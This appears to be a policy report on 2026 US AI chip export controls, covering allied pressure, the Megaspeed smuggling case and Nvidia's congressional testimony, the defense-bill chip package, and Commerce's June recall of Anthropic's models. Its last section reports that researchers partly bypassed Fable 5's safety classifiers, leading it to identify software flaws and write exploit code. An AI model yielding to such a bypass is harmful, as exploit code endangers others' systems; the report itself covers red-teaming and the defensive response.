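Supporters of the Act expect the threat of American controls to persuade allies to match US restrictions. FDD Action (2026) presents the Act as a way to close the "allied gap" within 150 days. Recent history partly supports this expectation. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, and within a year the Netherlands and Japan had adopted controls on some of the same kinds of machines. But they did so after private negotiations and could write their own rules. TSMC's compliance with US restrictions on Huawei is a closer precedent for direct pressure, although Taiwan depends on the United States for its defense far more than the Netherlands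 does.

The best precedent for the other side is the stricter satellite export rule that Congress adopted in the late 1990s. In response, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without controlled American parts and marketed it as free of US restrictions. China launched one in 2007. American suppliers lost business, and Congress relaxed the rule in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013.

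ASML could not quickly replace the American parts in its machines. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes their light sources, and replacing parts in equipment this precise takes years of testing. It might be possible for DUV machines, because a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, makes comparable lasers. But under the April bills, the clause on chips would still cover the redesigned machines. The Netherlands could then avoid the restrictions only by telling ASML to ignore American law, which ASML would be reluctant to do because it has so many American customers, employees and suppliers. The US government also has a reason for restraint, because Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants all need ASML's machines.

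The most likely result in the first year or two is therefore a grudging compromise in which the Dutch tighten their own rules and Washington accepts less than a perfect match. The danger to American suppliers comes later, when ASML and Tokyo Electron choose parts for future machines. The size of that danger may depend on what the negotiators cut in December. If they kept the ban on American technology but dropped the clause on chips, they made the Act easier for allies to accept but gave allied equipment makers a much stronger reason to design machines without American parts.

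## The Megaspeed case and the investigation of Nvidia

On December 8, 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a Chinese businessman had helped smuggle Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Congress is investigating what Nvidia knew, partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

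Megaspeed may have served Chinese customers by renting them chips in Southeast Asia, which was mostly legal until November 2026, or by helping move servers into China, which was illegal. The company records that have become public mainly concern rentals and equipment purchases, while the criminal case concerns smuggling.

### What Megaspeed bought

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters story, breaks down the $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. The total's 110 entries include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not show how much Megaspeed spent on chips. The equipment orders are more informative. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed the largest with Aivres Systems. Aivres is a California supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States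 blacklisted in 2023.

| Orders from Aivres | Units | Total price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with H100 chips | 3,450 | $843 million | $244,000 |
| Servers with H200 chips | 3,066 | $746 million | $243,000 |
| GB300 Blackwell modules | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |

The H100 and H200 servers would hold about 52,000 chips if each has eight, which is plausible at about $244,000 per server. A GB300 "module" priced at $3.2 million is probably a full rack of 72 chips, so the modules would add about 18,000 chips. The H100s and H200s alone would have nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger. But Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licenses.

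The main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both equal about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than Megaspeed's price for a GB300 module four months later. Apex therefore seems to have deposited roughly the full cost of the hardware, which makes the arrangement look less like an ordinary rental. This matters because chips acquired for a company headquartered in China have needed a license since November 2023, wherever the chips are. However, a large deposit doesn't make Apex the owner, and the agreement runs only to March 2028.

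Alibaba says Apex never violated US export restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026) reports that Nvidia responded to the records by saying its "policy is to comply."

### What prosecutors allege

The criminal case began with three people who worked for Super Micro, the California server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in March against co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors alleged that the three used false documents and a pass-through company to hide Chinese buyers and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. AFP's *US indicts three on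 smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the dummies as replicas that stood in for servers already shipped to China.

The December indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao and connects the scheme to Megaspeed. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his own companies to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

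The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) values the servers in the alleged scheme at more than $2.5 billion. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, blames "three rogue individuals" and says it began blocking Megaspeed in February 2025. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government and has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

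### Seventeen months between inspection and blacklist

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore police found no offense but warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

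BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until late November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which lists seven companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, and sets a presumption that BIS will deny any license to supply them. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and made no finding that diversion had occurred.

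Prosecutors may have wanted to avoid alerting suspects, but the delay left Megaspeed free to pursue more deals. Its records date the $804 million GB300 order to July 2025, the month after the inspection and Nvidia's ban. Another entry shows Megaspeed adding capacity for Apex for $1.1 billion, with delivery due by the end of February 2026. Nvidia's list alone could not stop such deals if other companies were willing to sell servers containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. An Entity List entry would have applied to all of those companies.

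### What Huang told Congress

Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated after his resignation in November, answered questions from both the House and the Senate in the first week of December. On December 1, he gave a closed-door interview to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that he said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. The committees' Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, released the transcript three days later. Bower's *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (2026) reports that, by the chairmen's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times.

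Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, opened by demanding that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had raised profits by endangering national security and "why our government let him do that."

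When Scott asked about smuggling, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He also said that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and the indictment came five days later.

The admission contrasts with Huang's May 2025 statement to reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that some lawmakers accused him of lying about the company's chip sales in China. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes his answer: "I made statements that were truthful." Whether the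 May 2025 statement was honest depends on what he had been told by then.

Nvidia's legal position depends on a similar question about what it knew. In his prepared remarks, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China. But under BIS's rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Nvidia could therefore be liable even if it had no proof that a customer was smuggling, although a criminal conviction would require willful conduct.

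Huang also told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer." This explanation is reasonable for a hidden buyer in China, since Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, but less convincing for Megaspeed, whose chief executive Huang knew personally. Super Micro also says it began blocking Megaspeed four months before Nvidia did. According to Fortune, Huang said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes.

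The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Members therefore have reason to ask whether the White House was protecting a company that its own agencies were investigating.

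The House Intelligence Committee announced a further, classified session with Nvidia's Jensen Huang for December 10 (*NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang Set to Appear for Classified Hearing*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report that Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. The closed session could examine evidence that the public hearing could not, such as the basis for a New York Times report that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. As of December 9, the session had not taken place.

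### Other smuggling cases

Senator Tom Cotton called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg," according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The joint statement of November counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the second Trump administration. The New York case is much larger than the other well-known ones:

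| Case | Chips | Value | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 | Over $2.5 billion | Front companies, false documents, dummy servers |
| Singapore, 2025 | Not public | $390 million | Lying to server suppliers about the end user |
| Texas, 2025 | Perhaps 5,000 H100s and H200s | At least $160 million | False labels and shipping papers |
| Florida, 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and 10 H100 supercomputers in failed attempts | $3.9 million in payments from China | Sham real estate company, shipment through third countries |

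The figures marked "perhaps" are the value divided by about $30,500 per chip, the price implied by Megaspeed's server orders. The New York figure is especially uncertain because an FBI official spoke in March of "hundreds of servers," which would be worth billions only if most were full racks at around $3 million each.

In the Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said that others in the same network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan." Singapore's authorities charged three men with fraud rather than with breaking American export rules, which Singapore does not enforce as its own law.

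### How many chips smugglers move

Published estimates of total smuggling vary widely because researchers must rely on indirect evidence. In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used largely press reports and market evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20. At $30,500 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. Stewart's estimate of $3 billion through Malaysia, which draws on trade data, would be nearly 100,000 chips at the same price.

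These figures cover different periods and routes, so they cannot simply be added. Trade data can miss falsely labeled goods, and press reports can repeat a smuggler's boasts. But if prosecutors prove anything close to the alleged $2.5 billion, the low end of the CNAS range will be hard to believe, because a single network would have moved several times that many chips.

### What BIS can do to find them

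BIS has few people for this work. It had roughly 600 employees in 2025, fewer than 200 of them enforcement agents. Grunewald and Fist found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the agency about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, for licensing and enforcement across all controlled products. The servers in the New York case were allegedly worth more than ten times the 2026 budget.

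Investigators usually begin with paperwork, such as the declarations that exporters file for shipments leaving the United States. Analysts can search these for new companies with unusually large orders. A server that goes directly from Taiwan to Malaysia does not appear in those filings, so BIS must get the records from the manufacturer, as it did from Nvidia in May 2025. Agents can also subpoena companies and stop suspicious shipments at American ports.

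BIS needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a buyer abroad. In recent years it has completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks annually across all products. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS's policy is to put the company on a warning list, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but the alleged dummy servers were meant to fool inspectors who had access. More inspectors would help only if they checked serial numbers or turned the machines on, and the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act could make those checks easier.

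Penalties have to outweigh large profits. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China in October 2026. Anyone who could still buy one at Megaspeed's recorded price and resell it there would make about $600,000 before expenses. A year earlier, when the Chinese price was a third as high, the profit would have been only about $40,000. The maximum prison term of 20 years is a serious deterrent to people living in the United States, but much less of one to Shao and Chang, who are beyond the reach of American courts unless another country hands them over.

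The joint statement also claims that Commerce has increased export control penalties eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no totals. In 2023, under Biden, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, so the comparison probably uses a narrower measure than total penalties under each president.

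### Paying whistleblowers

People inside a smuggling network may know things an inspector cannot see, such as which servers are empty cases and who paid for the real ones. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025 to reward insiders who share such information with BIS. The bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects because of their information, and protect them from retaliation by their employers.

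If an employee reports a $50 million diversion, the civil fine can reach twice that value, or $100 million, so the reward could be $10 million to $30 million. That is enough to compete with what a smuggler might pay for silence, and the money would come from fines instead of BIS's budget.

However, the reward depends on collecting the fine. A shell company in Malaysia may have no assets by the time BIS finds it, so the program would work best against established manufacturers and distributors that can pay. This could still be useful, because smugglers need those companies to get the servers, and the companies' employees see the orders before the machines leave.

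BIS would also need people to read the tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower program is the model for the bill, received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and has a far larger staff. A chip program would attract fewer tips, but even a few hundred credible ones a year could overwhelm BIS, which has fewer than 200 agents. Congress would therefore have to fund more investigators as well as the rewards. The whistleblower bill is not among the three export control bills that The Business Times names as part of the December 2026 defense bill.

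## The defense bill: failure in 2025 and the chip package of 2026

Congress has twice tried to write AI chip controls into the annual defense bill (the NDAA). In 2025, the Senate passed one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators removed it two months later. In 2026, the final negotiated text included the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, although the full Senate had never passed any of them. As of December 9, 2026, neither chamber had voted on that text.

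### American customers first

Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), and Elizabeth Warren was its leading Democratic supporter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), the main provision would have required Nvidia and AMD to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. To get an export license, a company would have had to certify that no American orders for the chip were waiting and that the sale would not delay new ones.

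Suppose Nvidia can make 500,000 chips of one model in a quarter and American customers have ordered 520,000. Nvidia could send none to China, because 20,000 American orders would be unfilled. If American orders fell to 450,000, it could apply to export the other 50,000. This mechanism would effectively have banned exports to China during a shortage and done little afterward. It would also have given large American buyers some influence over sales to China, since a cloud company could prolong the backlog by ordering more chips than it needed.

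Supporters presented this as a modest measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quotes their summary: "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm." The investor site Parameter lists Microsoft as a supporter, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic also backed the bill. All three buy or rent large numbers of chips, and Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers.

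Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights ‘America First’ export control proposal* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the leaders of both chambers to remove Banks's language. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If that was true, the certification would have added little for Nvidia beyond paperwork and legal risk. The company has since accepted similar terms under the January 2026 rule on the H200.

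### How negotiators removed it

Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put GAIN into his manager's amendment, the package of changes that the senator in charge of a bill brings to the floor. David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop GAIN. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that it would undermine the strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with the administration's recent chip deals with China. The Senate kept GAIN anyway and passed its defense bill 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025.

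The House bill had no matching provision, so GAIN's survival depended on the negotiators who combined the two bills. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on November 19 that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's effort, which made GAIN's chances "slim to none." Two weeks later, Jensen Huang argued against it in a meeting with Trump. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* notes that lawmakers removed the measure soon afterward. The meeting was probably not decisive, since the White House had already been working against GAIN for more than two months.

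Negotiators released the final text on December 7. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. GAIN would have required by law that American orders come before those sales. BIS's January rule includes a similar condition, but BIS can drop it without asking Congress.

Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that supporters of tighter controls turned next to the SAFE Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to reject for 30 months any application for a chip more powerful than those China could already buy. Congress had not passed the act when BIS opened the way for H200 sales six weeks later, but the 2026 package included a similar temporary ban.

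### How an outside bill gets into the defense bill

The two Armed Services committees write the defense bill, but Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs have jurisdiction over commercial export controls. By custom, the Armed Services leaders add a provision under another committee's jurisdiction to the final text only after that committee's chair and senior minority member "clear" it.

No law requires this consent, and party leaders can overrule a chair, but they seldom want to. Other chairs defend the custom because they expect to benefit from it, and in December the Senate usually needs unanimous consent to finish a long bill quickly. A chair who has been overruled on a matter in their committee's jurisdiction can object and use up days of floor time.

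The House and Senate must then pass identical text. They can appoint a formal conference committee, but its members are supposed to settle only the differences between the two chambers' bills, and anything new they add can draw a procedural objection. In most recent years, the leaders of the Armed Services committees have instead negotiated informally and written a new bill.

They did so again in 2026. The House text of December 8 is a new bill, and one of its opening sections concerns a joint explanatory statement, which serves the same purpose as a conference committee's report. Avoiding a formal conference mattered for the chip measures because neither chamber had passed them in its own defense bill. In a conference, opponents could have objected that the package exceeded the negotiators' authority.

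Once the leaders agree, ordinary members have little room to change the text. The House Rules Committee sets the terms of debate and can exclude amendments. If the Senate changes anything, the bill has to return to the House. So a member who likes the military pay provisions but dislikes the MATCH Act usually has to vote for both or against both.

### The 2027 bill, from June to December

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026, after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) calls politically charged debates, including one on the war with Iran. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on June 16. The first reports of a plan to fold all three chip bills into the Senate version appeared on July 14, according to Chow.

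The defense bill itself was in trouble by then. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July because of the Iran war. On July 22, the House passed its bill by only 216 votes to 212, without provisions comparable to the chip package. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had already said that they lacked the votes for that act.

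The statement in some accounts that the Senate "incorporated" the AI OVERWATCH Act in July can only mean that the act was in the text senators planned to take up. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. The committee's December announcement also traces the final text to those two versions and mentions no bill passed by the full Senate.

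Nvidia and AMD spent the fall trying to get the package removed or weakened. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a September 29 Politico report that both companies had increased their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. They wanted the administration to press lawmakers over the AI OVERWATCH Act and over proposed changes to the Chip Security Act. Huang was due to meet Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House that day. The companies argued, as Sacks had, that broad limits would speed up Chinese chipmaking and shut American firms out of a large market.

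That market was already shrinking for other reasons. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent. Nvidia could use these figures to argue that controls help Huawei. But the figures also weaken its claim that the bill would cost it a great deal, at least in the near term, because part of the decline is due to Beijing's purchasing policy.

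The companies had allies outside the industry. Two weeks after the midterm elections, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defense bill without chip provisions.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition on December 3. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, released the text on December 8.

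The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). China responded the same day. Haberler's *Çin, ABD'nin 2027 savunma tasarısındaki çip kısıtlamalarına tepki gösterdi* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as saying that politicizing trade and technology benefits nobody and calling on Washington to honor what the two countries had agreed.

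### What a veto would involve

To block the chip package, Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Congress once gave presidents the power to cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The defense bill extends military bonuses, authorizes construction on bases, and includes bills on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Each of these gives members of Congress who care little about chips a reason to want the bill to pass.

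Trump tried this before, in December 2020, when he vetoed the defense bill partly because it did not repeal the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term.

The 2026 bill may be less secure against a veto. It got 216 votes in the House in July, when 428 members voted. An override with the same turnout would take 286. The December text should do better because Democrats helped negotiate it, but those who oppose the Iran war may still vote no. The usual argument that a must-pass bill is safe from a veto assumes a large bipartisan majority, which this bill has not yet won.

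The bill's fate also depends on when it reaches the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. If the bill reaches him by December 22, it becomes law even without his signature, provided he doesn't veto it and Congress has not adjourned. If it reaches him later, he could kill it by leaving it unsigned until Congress ends, and Congress could not override him. Even if the bill arrived on December 22, Congress would have almost no time to override a veto if he waited until the last day to issue it. Lee reports that Trump had threatened to sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, but refusing to sign would not by itself stop a bill that arrived in time.

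Trump could also sign the bill and object to parts of it. When he signed the defense bill for fiscal year 2019, which contained ECRA, he issued a statement listing dozens of provisions that he said he would interpret in line with his constitutional powers. Such statements have no legal force, but presidents use them to tell agencies how to read the law. A statement on this bill might lead Commerce to treat its certifications to Congress as a formality. It would be much less useful against the ban on Blackwell sales, which leaves little to interpret.

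### What changed in a year

The table compares the two attempts as of December 9, 2026.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip package, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs approval | No | Yes, for all three bills |
| In the House's own defense bill | No | No |
| In a defense bill that the full Senate passed | Yes | No |
| White House | Lobbied to remove it | Divided over related controls |
| Main chip industry opponents | Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Nvidia and AMD |
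| Outcome | Negotiators removed it | In the final text, awaiting votes |

The consent of committee leaders and the attitude of the White House seem to have mattered more than a Senate majority, which clearly did not decide the outcome in either year.

Most of the committee support came before the Nvidia scandal. House Foreign Affairs approved the three bills between January and April 2026, and the plan to attach them dates from July, but Huang's relationship with Alice Huang became a public scandal only in November. The H200 decision better explains the early momentum. Trump announced it the day after negotiators released a defense bill without GAIN, and Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven days later.

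The scandal probably helped the package at the end. A Bloomberg story in The Business Times says criticism of Huang and Nvidia helped push lawmakers to back it, and Shepardson and Freifeld also link its momentum to the revelations. Bloomberg adds that support for controls grew after Huang testified. But his public testimony cannot explain Scott's consent, because the same story reports that Scott signed off before the hearing began. The earlier revelations or Huang's closed-door interview on December 1 could have influenced Scott.

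Commentators had predicted this effect. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, urged lawmakers to use the scandal to close loopholes. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, described growing calls in both parties for tighter limits after Trump vouched for Huang and the company reinstated him. Both pieces appeared before Scott gave his consent, so they show the political mood but not why he agreed.

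The change at the White House is better documented. In *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) use six unnamed sources to describe a fight inside the administration over companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Trump approved action against the companies in May, in August and on November 5, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler resisted. On November 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argued for the controls. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China." Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the majority, and then told the group to go ahead. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

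Later events fit this account. Within two weeks, BIS issued its rule on remote access, which it attributed to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Beijing responded angrily, as CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports. BIS then blacklisted Megaspeed. In 2025, the White House had fought GAIN while trying to protect its chip deals with China. By late November 2026, it had imposed new controls and accepted a dispute with Beijing over them, which weakened its case against the package.

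This was not an endorsement. The dispute Caputo and Curi describe was about diversion, and Trump could want to stop smuggling while keeping the right to license Blackwell sales. He also continued to support Huang. The Bloomberg and Reuters stories on the December text report no veto threat and no White House effort to remove the package like the one in 2025.

A split within the technology industry explains less, because Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic were already at odds with Nvidia in 2025 and GAIN failed anyway. Cloud companies also had a more direct interest in that bill, which would have given them priority for chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act offers them at most an exemption from licensing abroad, and only if the negotiators kept it.

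The vote count may have helped the package, although this is an inference. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and need 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so they needed at least seven members of the Democratic caucus. Democrats had already blocked the defense bill once and had publicly demanded votes on the chip bills in September. Adding measures that many Republicans also wanted was an easy way to gain Democratic support, much easier than a concession on Iran. In 2025, by contrast, the Senate had passed its bill easily.

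The effect of the midterm elections on the result is less clear. ASML's finance chief had hoped that politicians would reconsider the MATCH Act after the campaign, but the negotiators kept a version of it. In their stories, neither Bloomberg nor Reuters named the election as a reason for the package's progress.

Compromise also made the bills easier to accept. Banks had weakened the certifications in his bill by mid-July, before the lobbying that Politico reported in September, so that lobbying cannot have caused the change. The negotiators softened the MATCH Act, though they have not said at whose request. The final text still allows licensed H200 sales and bans only chip sales that BIS already presumes it will refuse, so Trump could sign it without changing much of his present policy on chip sales.

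## The June 2026 use of export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later, and full access returned on July 1. The department had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which covers goods, software and technology. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export under that law.

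### The executive order of June 2

Ten days earlier, Trump had promised a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," which they help the government choose. These partners get the model early, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

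Trump's order also says its section on frontier models does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for licensing, but the clause doesn't forbid licensing under another law, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce had only a consulting role in the new framework, but it already had export control authority under ECRA.

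Officials had until August 1 to design the framework, so none existed when Anthropic released its new models on June 9.

### The recall and the return

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to use in defending computer systems. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

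Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, who had found a partial way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the administration to lift the order. AP's *Cybersecurity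 Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports their argument that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for certain trusted partners the government had approved, including their foreign staff. He left the restriction on Fable 5, which had more safeguards, in place until June 30.

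In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and a share of its computing power for government testing. No statute or published rule required any of this.

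### What counts as exporting a model

Under BIS's regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also a "deemed export" to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control under these definitions.

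| Object of control | People affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce named the models in its letter, not their outputs |
| Access to the running model | All foreign users | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

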